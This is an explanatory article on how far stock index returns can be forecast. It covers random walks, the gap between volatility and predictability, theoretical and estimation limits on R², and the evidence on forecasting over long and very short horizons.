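# The random component of a stock index: how it limits short-term forecasts, and how to tell whether a sector is dominated by noise

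## Index levels, returns and the random walk

A stock index tracks the combined market value of a chosen group of shares. When news reports say that "the market" rose or fell, they mean an index, and fund managers compare their own results with it. Most of an index's movement from one day, week or month to the next cannot be forecast from information available beforehand, and analysts call that part of the movement random. Some analysts also use the size of the random part to judge whole sectors of a stock market. They regard a sector with a large random part as hard to forecast and therefore speculative.

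### What an index measures

The factsheet for NSE's *Nifty Smallcap 250*, an index of 250 smaller companies on the National Stock Exchange of India, gives a typical definition. The index equals the free-float market value of all its stocks (the value of the shares that the public can trade) relative to their value on a base date. The base date is 1 April 2005 and the base value is 1,000, so a reading of 5,000 would mean that the group is worth roughly five times what it was then. The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary, so the levels of two different indexes, such as 11,000 and 5,000, can't be meaningfully compared.

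A sector index does the same for the companies of one industry. Asia Index's *BSE AllCap Methodology* (2024), the rulebook for a family of indices on the Bombay Stock Exchange (BSE), covers eleven sector indices, including energy, healthcare and information technology. Larger companies get more weight, up to 33% for any one company and 63% for the top three combined. These limits are high enough that news about a single firm can move a whole sector index.

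The same rulebook also classifies companies by market value, or capitalisation. Ranked from largest to smallest, the companies that make up the first 70% of total market value are large-cap, the next 15% mid-cap and the last 15% small-cap. A small-cap index can hold companies from any industry, so it is not strictly a sector index, although researchers who compare Indian sectors tend to include it. Any difference between it and the sector indices may come from company size rather than industry.

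### Levels and returns

*An Alternative Framework for Time Series Decomposition and Forecasting* (Sen and Datta Chaudhuri, 2016) lists monthly averages of the daily values of the BSE Small Cap index. The average was 11,072 points in December 2014, 11,294 in January 2015 and 11,255 in February. Each figure is a level, the value of the index at a given time.

A return is the percentage change from one level to another. Between December and January the index rose 222 points from 11,072, a return of 2.0%. Between January and February it fell 39 points from 11,294, a return of −0.3%. The returns for the next four months were −1.8%, 2.9%, −2.8% and −1.5%.

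The levels from December to June all lie between 10,894 and 11,375, so one month's level was a decent guide to the next. The returns, however, vary from month to month and change sign, and January's gain was no help in predicting February's return. An investor earns the return, so a forecast that is close to the correct level may still be worthless.

Two statistics describe how widely returns scatter. The variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. For the six returns above, whose mean is about −0.2%, it is roughly 4 squared percentage points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same unit as the returns. Here it is about 2.0%, meaning that a typical month's return was about two percentage points from the mean.

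In finance, the standard deviation of returns is called volatility. Six monthly averages are far too few to characterise an index. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) uses data on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from January 1950 to July 2009. Over that period the index grew by an average of 0.57% a month, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. The average growth was about a seventh of the size of a typical monthly move.

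### The random walk

A random walk is a series whose next change cannot be forecast from its past, apart from a constant average drift. In symbols:

Y(t) = Y(t−1) + d + e(t)

Y(t) is the level now, Y(t−1) is the level one period ago, d is the drift and e(t) is a shock with an average of zero. For stock indices, analysts usually apply the formula to the logarithm of the level. A change in the logarithm is approximately a percentage change, so a 2% shock has the same size at 5,000 points as at 11,000.

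If an index follows this formula, the best forecast of its next level is the latest level plus the drift. Over a month or less, the drift is so small compared with the shocks that a forecaster can often leave it out and predict that next month's level will equal this month's. This no-change forecast takes no skill or statistics, and it would have missed the Small Cap index by 1.9% on average over the six months from January to June 2015. A forecasting model is worth having only if it beats the no-change forecast, which is why *Simple forecasting models*, a set of Duke University course pages, recommends it as a benchmark. The pages also warn that no-change forecasts can look perfect at first glance on a chart, because they trace the same path as the data one period late, even though they are wrong in every period.

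Nau checked whether the S&P 500's monthly changes were correlated with those of earlier months, found no significant pattern, and concluded that the index looks like an almost perfect random walk. However, the index fell by 24.5% in October 1987, more than five standard deviations, and by 18.6% in October 2008, more than four (both falls measured in logarithms). If the shocks followed a bell curve, 714 months should not have contained even one fall that large. The index was also more volatile in some periods than in others. Neither the extreme falls nor the changing volatility would help anyone predict the direction of the next move, but both count against the stricter textbook version of the random walk that Nau uses, in which every shock comes from the same distribution.

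### Why a random walk seems to have trends

People who see a chart of a random walk for the first time rarely believe that it is one, because it climbs for a while, levels off, slides and recovers. These patterns appear because each level is the previous level plus a new shock, so the shocks accumulate. Utrecht University's teaching page *Random walk* shows by repeated substitution that today's level is the sum of every shock so far, and that the effect of an old shock never fades.

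Coin tosses can produce what looks like a trend. Suppose an index starts at 100, rises one point for each head and falls one point for each tail, and ten tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, tails. Six heads and four tails is an ordinary result, but the level goes 101, 102, 101, 102, 103, 104, 103, 104, 103, 102, which on a chart looks like a rally, a peak and the start of a decline. The level has no tendency to return to 100 after a lucky run, so the gain remains on the chart as a plateau. The levels after 99 and 100 tosses also share 99 tosses, so neighbouring points lie close together and the line looks smooth and directed, even though each step is a fresh toss.

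The apparent trends in a random walk can be large. The variances of independent shocks add, so the variance of the total change after k periods is k times that of one period, and the standard deviation is √k times as large. For an index with no drift and the S&P 500's monthly standard deviation of 4.2%, the standard deviation of the total change over five years (60 months) is 4.2% × √60, or about 33%. Roughly one such index in three would end up further than that from where it began, in either direction. Most investors would call that a bull or bear market and offer an explanation for it.

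A random walk can look enough like a real price chart to fool a professional. Burton Malkiel, a Princeton economist, had students chart an imaginary stock that started at fifty dollars and moved half a point a day on the toss of a coin. He showed the result to a chartist, someone who forecasts prices from the shapes on charts, and the chartist advised buying at once. Williams and Dobelman (2020) recount an earlier demonstration in *The Birth of the Efficient Market Hypothesis*. In 1959, Harry Roberts, a Chicago statistician, drew random numbers from a bell curve, added them to an arbitrary starting price, and got something that looked a lot like the Dow Jones average.

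The monthly average of the Small Cap index halved from 10,647 in October 2010 to 5,227 in August 2013, then more than doubled to 11,578 by August 2015. Real trends may have driven both the fall and the rise, but the chart alone cannot show whether they did, because random walks can also produce shapes like this.

In this literature, "random" means unforecastable, so random price movements can still have causes. Nau points out that the peaks and valleys did happen for reasons, which people can usually name afterwards. A forecaster cares whether those reasons would have let anyone predict the pattern in advance.

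### A short history of the idea

The French broker Jules Regnault wrote about the random movement of prices in 1863, but the mathematics begins with Bachelier (1900), in *Théorie de la spéculation*, a doctoral thesis on the Paris exchange. Bachelier thought that too many factors drive prices for anyone to forecast them mathematically. He argued that at any quoted price there are as many buyers, who expect a rise, as sellers, who expect a fall, so their expectations cancel out after allowing for the interest due to the holder. Traders can still consider a large move more or less likely, and Bachelier set out to find the law of those probabilities. Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues (2000), in *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation*, summarise the thesis's governing principle as "the expectation of the speculator is zero", and credit it with introducing the mathematics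 of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk.

Mathematicians, including Andrey Kolmogorov, built on the thesis, but most economists came to it much later. In the meantime, the statistician Maurice Kendall studied fifty years of Chicago wheat prices and reported in 1953 that they seemed to wander, "almost as if once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price. He expected economists to resist this conclusion "very strongly" (quoted in the blog The Stone City, 2004).

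In 1965 Paul Samuelson, who had been circulating Bachelier's work among economists, proved that price changes must be unpredictable in a market where traders have already acted on everything they can anticipate. He also warned that a proof from axioms cannot establish how real markets behave. Fama (1970) then reviewed the evidence and gave the idea its standard form, that a market is efficient if prices "fully reflect" the available information. Fama admitted that this definition is too general to test as it stands, and sorted the existing tests by whether they allowed a forecaster to use past prices only, all public information, or private information as well. Any statement that a price is unpredictable has to specify this information set, meaning the information the forecaster is allowed to use.

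The random walk is not an exact description of stock prices. Lo and MacKinlay (1987), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, rejected the model for weekly US returns between 1962 and 1985, largely because of the behaviour of small stocks.

### Three properties inside one claim

The claim about speculative sectors comes from Sen and Datta Chaudhuri (2016), who split an index into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a leftover that they call the random component. In *Decomposition of Time Series Data of Stock Markets and its Implications*, they list among the beliefs worth checking that "the small cap sector is more random, hence speculative". They also expect the random component to help explain a sector's volatility, and they hold that nobody can forecast it effectively. In their study of the Small Cap index, they reason that the sector should have a strong random component because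 it is speculative, and also that a dominant random component makes a sector speculative.

At least three different properties are in play here, and a sector can have any one of them without the others.

Volatility is how much an index moves, while predictability is the share of the variance of its returns that the best forecast from a given information set can explain. An index that rises 5% in every odd month and falls 5% in every even one is highly volatile, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can forecast it perfectly. If an index instead moves half a percent up or down each month on the toss of a coin, its volatility is a tenth as large and its predictability is zero. Bachelier separated the two in 1900, when he gave up on predicting the direction of price moves and studied their likely size.

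Speculation is harder to define. Roughly, a price is speculative to the extent that people buy in the hope of selling to someone else for more, with little regard to what the business will earn. When a small drug company is waiting for the result of a clinical trial, its shares may jump or collapse on the day, and nobody outside the trial can say which, yet every trader may be carefully estimating what the drug would earn. By contrast, shares may climb gently for a year because each buyer counts on a later buyer to pay more. Their volatility is low and the next month's gain is fairly easy to guess for a while, but the price is entirely speculative.

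Volatility, predictability and speculation each need their own measure. Volatility can be measured from past returns alone. Measuring predictability requires forecasts made from a stated information set and tested on returns that were not used to build the model. Measuring speculation requires evidence from outside the price record, such as an estimate of what the companies are worth or information about who is buying and why.

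## The smallest error a forecast can reach

Real indices depart a little from the random walk, so a good forecaster can do slightly better than predicting the average drift. The size of the improvement depends on how well today's information predicts next month's return, and on how much of that relationship anyone can learn from the limited data.

### Splitting a return in two

Take a forecaster with an information set I who wants to keep the average squared error as small as possible. The best forecast of the return r is then its conditional expectation, E[r | I], which is the average return over all the occasions on which the forecaster would have had exactly this information. Call it f, and call the rest of the return e:

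r = f + e

The rest, e, averages zero whatever I contains. If it were positive on average in some situation that the forecaster could recognise, f would already include that amount. It follows that e is uncorrelated with f, so the variances add:

Var(r) = Var(f) + Var(e)

Var(e) is the irreducible error. Predictability, or R², is the forecast's share of the total variance, Var(f)/Var(r). Suppose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.2%, as those of the S&P 500 did in Nau's data, and the best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.42%. The variances are 17.6 and 0.18 squared percentage points, so R² is 1%.

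Any other forecast g from the same information has an expected squared error of Var(e) plus the average of (f − g)². The second term can't be negative, so nobody with this information can get below Var(e) except by luck.

Somebody with different information may be able to reach a smaller error. Suppose a drug company makes up 10% of a healthcare index and will publish a trial result on Friday. Its shares will rise by 20% if the trial succeeded and fall by 20% if it failed, with even odds, so the result will move the index by 2% in either direction. Other events during the week add an independent movement with a standard deviation of 2%, which nobody can forecast. For the public, R² is zero and the typical error is 2.8%. For a statistician who has already seen the trial data, R² is 50% and the typical error is 2%. The variance of the irreducible error is therefore twice as large for the public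 as for the statistician, although both are forecasting the same index over the same week.

The irreducible error also changes over time. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) notes that the variance of returns is strongly forecastable because turbulent periods cluster. A forecaster can therefore often tell when next month's error will probably be large.

### From R² to errors and correct calls

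The typical error of the best forecast is √(1−R²) times the volatility of returns, so a small R² hardly reduces it. An R² of 1% cuts the error by 0.5%, and halving the error would take an R² of 75%.

People often care more about direction. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves and there is no drift, the forecast has the right sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π

The formula comes from geometry. The correlation between the best forecast and the return is √R². Two bell-curve variables with that correlation behave like two readings of one random point in a plane, taken along axes that meet at an angle whose cosine is √R². The forecast gets the direction wrong when the readings have opposite signs, which happens when the point lands in either of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the axes. With no predictability, the axes are at 90 degrees and the wedges fill half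 the plane, so the forecast is wrong half the time. At an R² of 1%, the angle narrows to 84.3 degrees and the wedges fill 46.8% of the plane.

| R² | Cut in typical error | Typical error if volatility is 4.2% | Correct direction calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 4.19% | 52.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.18% | 53.2% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.09% | 57.2% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 3.76% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 2.97% | 75.0% |

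For small values, R² is roughly proportional to the square of directional accuracy's edge over 50%, so doubling the edge requires four times the R². *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample $R^2$ and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) also relates the two measures quadratically.

If the S&P 500's monthly returns are normally distributed around average growth of 0.57%, someone who predicts a rise every month will be right about 55% of the time without any forecasting ability. A 53% hit rate on such an index is worse than always predicting a rise. Even on an index with no average growth, a forecaster whose true hit rate is 53.2% would need about 980 months, more than eighty years, before the expected record was two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

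### Why competition should keep R² low

Suppose an index stands at 100 and traders learn something which implies that it will be worth 103 on Friday. They buy at once, and the price jumps to about 103 within minutes. The rise still happens, but in the minutes after the news instead of over the week, and what the index does between then and Friday is again anyone's guess. Paul Samuelson's 1965 proof is a general version of this story. Applied to the return on an index, it needs roughly four premises:

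1. Enough traders have the information and can work out what return it implies.
2. They buy when the expected return exceeds the return they require for holding the index, and sell when it falls short.
3. They have enough money, and can borrow and sell short cheaply enough, to go on trading until the gap closes.
4. The return they require is the same every month.

If all of them hold, E[r | I] is constant and R² is zero. Markets and the weather are both complicated, but a good market forecast also attracts money that removes the pattern behind it, while a good weather forecast doesn't change the weather. *Markets Are Not Random* calls this feedback reflexivity and lists it as a source of difficulty peculiar to markets.

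In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices cannot reflect all available information, because research costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could find, nobody could recover its cost, so nobody would do it, and prices could not reflect its findings. Some predictability must therefore remain for those who do the research to profit from. Their argument does not establish how much, and R² could still be zero for anyone who relies on free information such as past prices.

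The premise about money and borrowing also fails at times. *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability* (Huang and Zhou, 2017) mentions trading costs, scarce funding and borrowing limits as reasons why traders may not exploit a profitable pattern.

The strongest objection to the claim that R² should be exactly zero is that the return investors require can change. Investors who fear for their jobs in a recession may want a higher return for holding shares than they did in the boom. Share prices then fall until the expected return is high enough, and anyone who can recognise a recession can correctly forecast above-average returns. This is not free profit, because the extra return compensates investors for taking a risk when few people want to. Predictable returns therefore do not prove that a market is inefficient. Required returns probably change over years more than days, so the case for a low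 R² over short horizons mostly still holds.

### How high R² could go in theory

Competition ought to stop R² from growing very large, even if required returns vary, and Stephen Ross worked out a limit in 2005. The derivation starts from how investors value money in different circumstances. An extra dollar matters more to them after a crash than in a boom. Let M be the weight they put on a dollar in each possible future, scaled so that its average is 1, and let r now be the return in excess of a safe investment. The rest takes a few steps:

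- Investors who are content with their holdings must find that the weighted excess return averages zero, E[M·r | I] = 0. Otherwise they would buy more or sell some.
- Because M averages 1, this means that E[r | I] = −Cov(M, r | I). Shares offer a positive expected return because they do badly when money matters most.
- A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the square of the expected return is at most Var(M | I) × Var(r | I).
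- Averaged over many months, the variance of the expected return is therefore at most V × Var(r), where V is the largest value that Var(M | I) takes. Dividing by Var(r) gives R² ≤ V.

To put a number on V, Ross considered the most risk-averse investor in the economy and assumed that this investor's wealth is the market portfolio. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient γ. When the market rises by 1%, this investor's M falls by about γ%, so the standard deviation of M is about γ times the market's volatility σ, and

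R² ≤ γ²σ²

Huang and Zhou set γ at 10, which describes a very cautious person who would give up about 4.4% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss for 10% of it. With US data from 1959 to 2013, this γ gives a bound of 20.16% for monthly returns. Ross thought a γ of 5 was large enough, which would lower the bound to about 5%.

The asset's volatility drops out in the last step of the derivation. A low-volatility utilities index and a volatile small-cap index in the same market therefore have the same ceiling on R², so theory gives no reason to think the more volatile one must be less predictable.

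No known predictor comes near a monthly R² of 20%, so Ross's bound rules out very little. Zhou (2010), in *How much stock return predictability can we expect from an asset pricing model?*, tightened it by calculating how much predictability a particular economic model allows. If M depends only on consumption growth in the model, for example, the bound is proportional to the squared correlation between consumption growth and the M implied by market prices, so a low correlation makes the bound tighter. Huang and Zhou tightened it further and applied the result to three leading models of why required returns vary. In one, investors become more risk-averse in recessions; in another, long-run growth prospects shift slowly; in the third, the risk of a rare economic disaster changes over time. The bounds on monthly R² were between zero and 0.67%. Eight known predictors of the S&P 500 had R² values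 between 0.66% and 1.78%, and each exceeded its bound under all three models.

Huang and Zhou conclude that the models leave out whatever drives required returns. But their comparison may exaggerate the gap, because some of the predictability they measured may be luck. They chose the eight predictors for having forecast the market significantly, and measured each R² on the same data they used to fit the regression.

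### Why a tiny R² can still be worth money

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, worked out what a given R² is worth to an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset, likes a high average return and dislikes variance. An investor without a forecast always holds the same proportion in shares. One with a forecast holds more when it is high and less when it is low. The forecast raises the average excess return on the portfolio by a proportion of

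(R² / (1 − R²)) × ((1 + S²) / S²)

which is close to R²/S² when both are small. S is the Sharpe ratio of shares, their average excess return divided by its standard deviation.

The important comparison is therefore between R² and S², which is also tiny. In monthly US data since 1871, the Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so S² was about 1.2%. Campbell and Thompson used the ratio of ten-year average earnings to the share price as a predictor. After they ruled out forecasts that made no economic sense, such as a negative reward for holding shares, its out-of-sample R² was 0.43%. That R² would raise the share of correct direction calls only to about 52%, but it is 36% of S² (0.43/1.2), so the investor's average excess return would rise by more than a third. For an investor with a γ of 3, the gain is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

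Part of the gain compensates for extra risk, since the investor with a forecast sometimes invests heavily in shares. The formula also ignores trading costs and assumes that the investor knows the forecasting relation, but in practice the investor has to estimate it.

The formula also helps check claims of forecasting success. At a monthly R² of 5%, the average excess return would be more than five times the average without a forecast. Campbell and Thompson write that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe", and that investors should suspect they are spurious.

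### Estimation from limited data

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows f, the best forecast that the information allows. Real forecasters have to estimate f from past returns, and the estimate is noisy. Their expected squared error is the irreducible error plus the average squared gap between their forecast and f.

In an ordinary regression, each coefficient estimated from n months of data adds roughly 1/n of the noise variance to the squared error. A model with k predictors can therefore expect an out-of-sample R² of about

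R² − (1 − R²) × k/n

Campbell and Thompson point out that if the true R² is zero, the expected out-of-sample R² is negative. If the true R² is 0.5%, a model with one predictor needs about 200 months of data, nearly seventeen years, just to match the historical average. Ten predictors that together explain 0.5% would need 166 years. With five years of monthly data on a sector index, a single predictor would need a true R² of 1.6% to match the historical average.

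These are averages, and actual results can differ greatly from them by luck. *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of Campbell and Thompson's paper, showed that a variable is quite likely to do badly for a long time even when it does predict returns and the relation never changes.

Modern machine-learning models can have thousands of coefficients, far more than there are months of data. To handle this, researchers shrink the coefficients towards zero. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) studies random-feature models, which regress returns on a large number of random nonlinear combinations of a few predictors. Such a model can beat a constant forecast of zero only if the shrinkage exceeds a certain threshold and the signal is strong enough. The signal has to be stronger still if the relation between predictors and returns drifts over time.

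### The limits-to-learning gap

If estimation hides part of the signal, the true R² may be higher than any R² forecasters have measured. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) propose a way to calculate a lower bound on the difference.

Their method uses the fact that many models, including random-feature regressions, forecast with a weighted sum of the returns in the training data. The weights depend on the predictors and can be read off the fitted model. Each past return contained noise, so the same weights show how much old noise goes into each new forecast. Chen and colleagues define the limits-to-learning gap, L, as the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test months. Fitted noise alone then adds L times the noise variance to the squared error, and the total error must be at least (1 + L) times the noise variance. Rearranging gives a lower bound:

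true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

Suppose L is 0.5. If returns were pure noise, the model should have an out-of-sample R² of about −50%. If its R² is only −20%, some signal must have offset part of the damage from noise. The formula puts the true R² at 20% or more, even though the model's forecasts were useless.

Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 20,000 random features on monthly US data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. The measured R² for market returns was negative, but they report that the true value is "at least 20%". Their 95% lower bounds, which allow for sampling error, are 9% with one type of random feature and 19% with another. The best forecasting models they tried reached an R² of 1% and 2%.

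A true monthly R² of 20% would be extraordinary. By Chen and colleagues' own formulas, an investor who knew the relation could time the market with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, compared with the 0.37 that Campbell and Thompson found for holding shares. The R² would also lie right at Ross's bound for a γ of 10 and far above the bound for a γ of 5. Chen and colleagues accept that this is a serious challenge for standard theory. They answer that investors can't learn the relation either, so nobody can trade it away. That is coherent, but it means that the lack of rich market-timers can't count against the claim, and the evidence has to come from the bound itself.

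The bound assumes that noise has the same variance in the training and test periods, and it is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose there is no signal at all, but the noise variance is 25% higher in the test period. The noise fitted in the calmer training years is then smaller relative to the test returns, so the model scores −0.8L instead of −L. The formula gives a "true" R² of 0.2L/(1 + L), which is 10% when L is 1 and approaches 20% as L grows. A 10% difference in variance can produce a bound of up to 9%. Modest changes in volatility could therefore produce both of the published figures even if there were no signal.

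To guard against changing volatility, Chen and colleagues divided each return by the volatility of the previous 36 months and capped extreme values. They also tested the method on simulated pure noise whose volatility rises and falls, and the 95% bound correctly stayed below the true value. However, the simulated volatility keeps returning to the same long-run average, so this is a weak test of how the method handles a lasting difference in volatility between two eras. The rescaling should remove most of that difference, but even a small remainder matters when L is large.

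There are other reasons to discount the figures. For each type of feature, Chen and colleagues report the highest bound they found across models of different sizes, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. The 20% is also for rescaled and capped returns, so it isn't directly comparable with an R² for ordinary returns.

The method does better on some other series. For the US Treasury bill rate, the bound was 10%, and one of the more complex models reached it. Across the fourteen series studied, the bounds from one type of feature had a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² that any model achieved. The gap seems to be useful for deciding where forecasters should look, but nobody has found the signal in market returns.

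In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation for the failure: the predictors may contain no signal. They fitted similar models to the same family of predictors, with training windows of one to ten years, and none beat the historical average. The models performed best when shrinkage was so heavy that their forecasts reduced to the historical average. Models trained on the real predictors did not significantly outperform models trained on randomly reshuffled ones. These results fit that explanation, but a signal too complex to learn from ten years of data would produce similar ones.

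A predictor can be useful even if its measured R² is poor. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, bought or sold the market according to whether a predictor was high or low, without estimating any return. The predictors typically had a negative out-of-sample R², yet on average the portfolios earned significantly more than their exposure to the market would explain. So Chen and colleagues are probably right that measured R² understates true predictability, but their figure of 20% has less support. Their best model, picked after the fact, explained 2% of the variance of market returns, and the remaining 7 to 17 percentage points depend entirely on the bound.

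## Why short horizons are harder, and in what sense

A forecast of an index's level will be much more accurate for tomorrow than for next year. Yet people who study markets generally regard the short run as harder to forecast, because they can usually predict a smaller share of an index's movement over a day or a month than over several years.

### Drift and the square root of time

An illustrative index stands at 10,000 points, drifts up by 8% a year and has an annual volatility (standard deviation) of 16%. It follows a random walk with bell-curve shocks, and all percentages are changes in the logarithm of the level. Drift grows in proportion to time, so monthly drift is a twelfth of the annual drift, or 0.67%. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, so the monthly figure is 16%/√12, or 4.6%.

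| Horizon | Drift | Standard deviation | Drift divided by standard deviation | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.03% | 1.0% | 0.03 | 51% |
| Month | 0.67% | 4.6% | 0.14 | 56% |
| Year | 8% | 16% | 0.5 | 69% |
| Ten years | 80% | 51% | 1.6 | 94% |

The index falls over a year only if the random part of the return is below −8%, which is half a standard deviation below its average. A normally distributed variable falls below that point 31% of the time, so the index has a 69% chance of rising.

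A forecast that adds the drift to the latest value will typically miss the level by about 100 points over a day, 460 over a month and 1,600 over a year. On this index, the no-change forecast predicts tomorrow's level to within 1%, so a model that does the same is no improvement.

A rise is more likely over longer horizons only because of drift, so someone who always predicts "up" will be right on 51% of days and in 69% of years without any skill. The R² of this forecast is zero at every horizon, because a constant forecast explains none of the variation in returns.

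Drift can easily be mistaken for skill. Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, combined two machine-learning models to forecast the shares of 14 large US companies. The combined model predicted the direction correctly 57.0% of the time over 30 trading days and 97.6% of the time over 365. Its R² fell from −4% to −21%, so it was worse than a constant forecast at both horizons. Mostafa and colleagues attribute most of the 97.6% to the high proportion of rises in their data, and suggest judging the model by how far its accuracy exceeds the proportion of rises over short horizons.

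The 30-day results also suggest little skill. For 12 of the 14 companies, the hit rates of the two models, each used alone, add up to exactly 100% (for Apple, 54.6% and 45.4%). The simplest explanation is that one model predicted a fall every day and the other predicted a rise.

### A predictor that changes slowly

R² can also rise with the horizon if expected returns depend on something that changes slowly. Let x be the amount by which a predictor raises or lowers next month's expected return relative to the average. Suppose that x explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns, and that each month's x is φ times the previous month's, plus a new shock, where φ, the predictor's persistence, is 0.98.

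If x is 1% today, the predictor adds 1% to the expected return for the first month, 0.98% for the second, 0.96% for the third, and so on. Over twelve months these amounts add up to 10.8%. The forecast for the year is therefore 10.8 times as large as the forecast for a month, and its variance is 10.8², or 116, times as large. The variance of the return itself is only about 12 times as large, because most of the return consists of independent shocks that partly cancel. The twelve-month R² is 0.5% × 116/12, or 4.8%. For K months, the formula is

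R²(K) = R²(1) × [(1 − φᴷ)/(1 − φ)]² / K

This assumes that the forecaster knows the relation exactly, that it never changes, and that monthly returns are almost uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add. If the shocks to x were unrelated to returns, the persistence of x would add a little to the variance of the annual return, and R² would be 4.6% instead.

With these numbers, R² peaks at about 10% after five years. It then declines because little of today's x is left, while new shocks keep accumulating. A less persistent predictor gives an earlier, lower peak. If only half of x carried over each month, the same monthly R² of 0.5% would rise to 0.56% over two months and fall to 0.17% over a year.

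Even an R² of 4.8% changes the forecast for the illustrative index only slightly. The typical error over a year falls from 16% to 15.6%. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 3.5% around their average of 8%, so the forecaster would predict a fall in only about one year in ninety and would otherwise agree with someone who always predicts a rise.

### The dispute over long-horizon evidence

The best-known candidate for a slow predictor is the dividend yield, which is a year's dividends divided by the share price. Fama and French (1988), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, used it to forecast returns on New York Stock Exchange shares between 1927 and 1986. The yield typically explained less than 5% of the variance of monthly or quarterly returns, but often more than 25% of the variance of two- to four-year returns.

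Fama and French gave two reasons for the increase. First, expected returns are persistent, so their variance grows faster than the horizon, as in the calculation above. Second, when investors start to require a higher return, prices drop, and the drop roughly offsets the later gains, so the variance of long-horizon returns grows more slowly than it otherwise would.

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, objected that R² would rise in the same way even if the dividend yield predicted nothing. Their data, from 1926 to 2004, contain only about fifteen separate five-year periods. Researchers therefore use overlapping periods, with a new one starting every year, so one exceptional year appears in five of them. Because the dividend yield barely changes from year to year, all five pair the exceptional return with nearly the same yield. If that yield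 happened to be high, the regression counts a single coincidence five times.

Boudoukh and colleagues simulated 100,000 histories of 75 years each, in which a series as persistent as the dividend yield had no effect on returns. Among the histories where the one-year R² exceeded 0.5% by luck, the five-year R² was on average 4.6 times as large. In the actual US data, the five-year R² was 4.0 times as large as the one-year R² (20.8% versus 5.2%).

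Their formula for how luck grows with the horizon is the same as the one above for a genuine predictor. At the dividend yield's annual persistence of 0.953, both give a five-year R² about 4.1 times the one-year R². A rising R² therefore can't be used to tell a genuine slow-moving predictor from a useless one, and longer horizons add almost no evidence to the one-year result. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) still reports that R², measured on the data used for fitting, rises with the horizon for every standard predictor it tests, though it also warns of overfitting.

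Overlapping periods can also inflate statistical significance at horizons of up to a month. *Cross-Market Alpha* (2026) calculates that a common correction for the overlap raises the t-statistic, the usual measure of significance, by about 21% at a horizon of 21 trading days, even if the daily signal is constant.

Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, used evidence from dividends to defend the view that returns are predictable. When prices are low relative to dividends, the dividend yield is high, and it can return to normal only if prices rise faster than usual or dividends grow more slowly. If returns are unpredictable, a high yield should forecast weak dividend growth, but in US data from 1927 to 2004 it did not. Cochrane simulated markets with unpredictable returns, and dividend growth was as unresponsive as in the real data in only 1–2% of samples. However, he agreed with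 Boudoukh and colleagues that regressions over one to five years add little or nothing to the one-year regression.

The argument depends on dividend growth being unpredictable, and longer records provide evidence against that. Bai (2022), in *150 Years of Return Predictability Around the World*, examined 16 developed countries with data going back to the 1870s. Dividend yields predicted dividend growth in 14 of them, including the United States. Out of sample, dividend yields forecast share returns better than the historical average only in the UK. Ang and Bekaert, in *Stock Return Predictability*, reached the opposite conclusion to Fama and French. They found that dividend yields helped to forecast returns only over short horizons, in combination with the short-term interest rate.

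The mathematics of slow-moving predictors is sound, but the evidence that the dividend yield predicts returns is weak. An annual forecast can explain more than a monthly one only if the monthly R² reflects real predictability.

### Predictability over seconds

Returns over a few seconds are much easier to forecast than returns over a month. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied all trades and quotes for the large US companies in the S&P 100 during 2019 and 2020. Each day they fitted models to the previous five days and tested them on that day. For the median company, the out-of-sample R² was about 10% over the next five seconds and 4% over the next thirty. The models predicted the direction of five-second returns correctly about 64% of the time.

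The most useful predictors were the balance between purchases and sales, the latest price change, and the balance between the shares traders were offering to buy and to sell. All three worked best when computed over the last tenth of a second. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues do not try to explain why these predictors work, but one likely reason is that large investors split their orders. Somebody who wants 50,000 shares may buy a few hundred at a time, so a burst of purchases suggests more will follow.

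This information goes out of date quickly. For Intel, R² over five seconds dropped from 14% to 2.5% if the data arrived a hundredth of a second late, and the models could not forecast returns beyond about three minutes. Most investors therefore cannot use the signal. The few firms that can use it have spent heavily on fast connections, and Aït-Sahalia and colleagues expect such barriers to make this predictability last longer than the kind anyone can exploit.

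Some of the 10% may not be profit a trader could collect. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues measured each return from the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes to the average price of the trades that followed. Purchases usually happen at the higher quote, so a predictable run of purchases counts as a positive return even if neither quote moves. They report similar results with other definitions of the return, but a trader would still have to pay fees and the gap between the quotes.

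A five-second signal is also almost useless for a daily forecast. A US trading day contains 4,680 five-second intervals. If their returns are uncorrelated and have the same variance, a signal with an R² of 10% for the first interval explains about 0.002% of the variance of the day's return.

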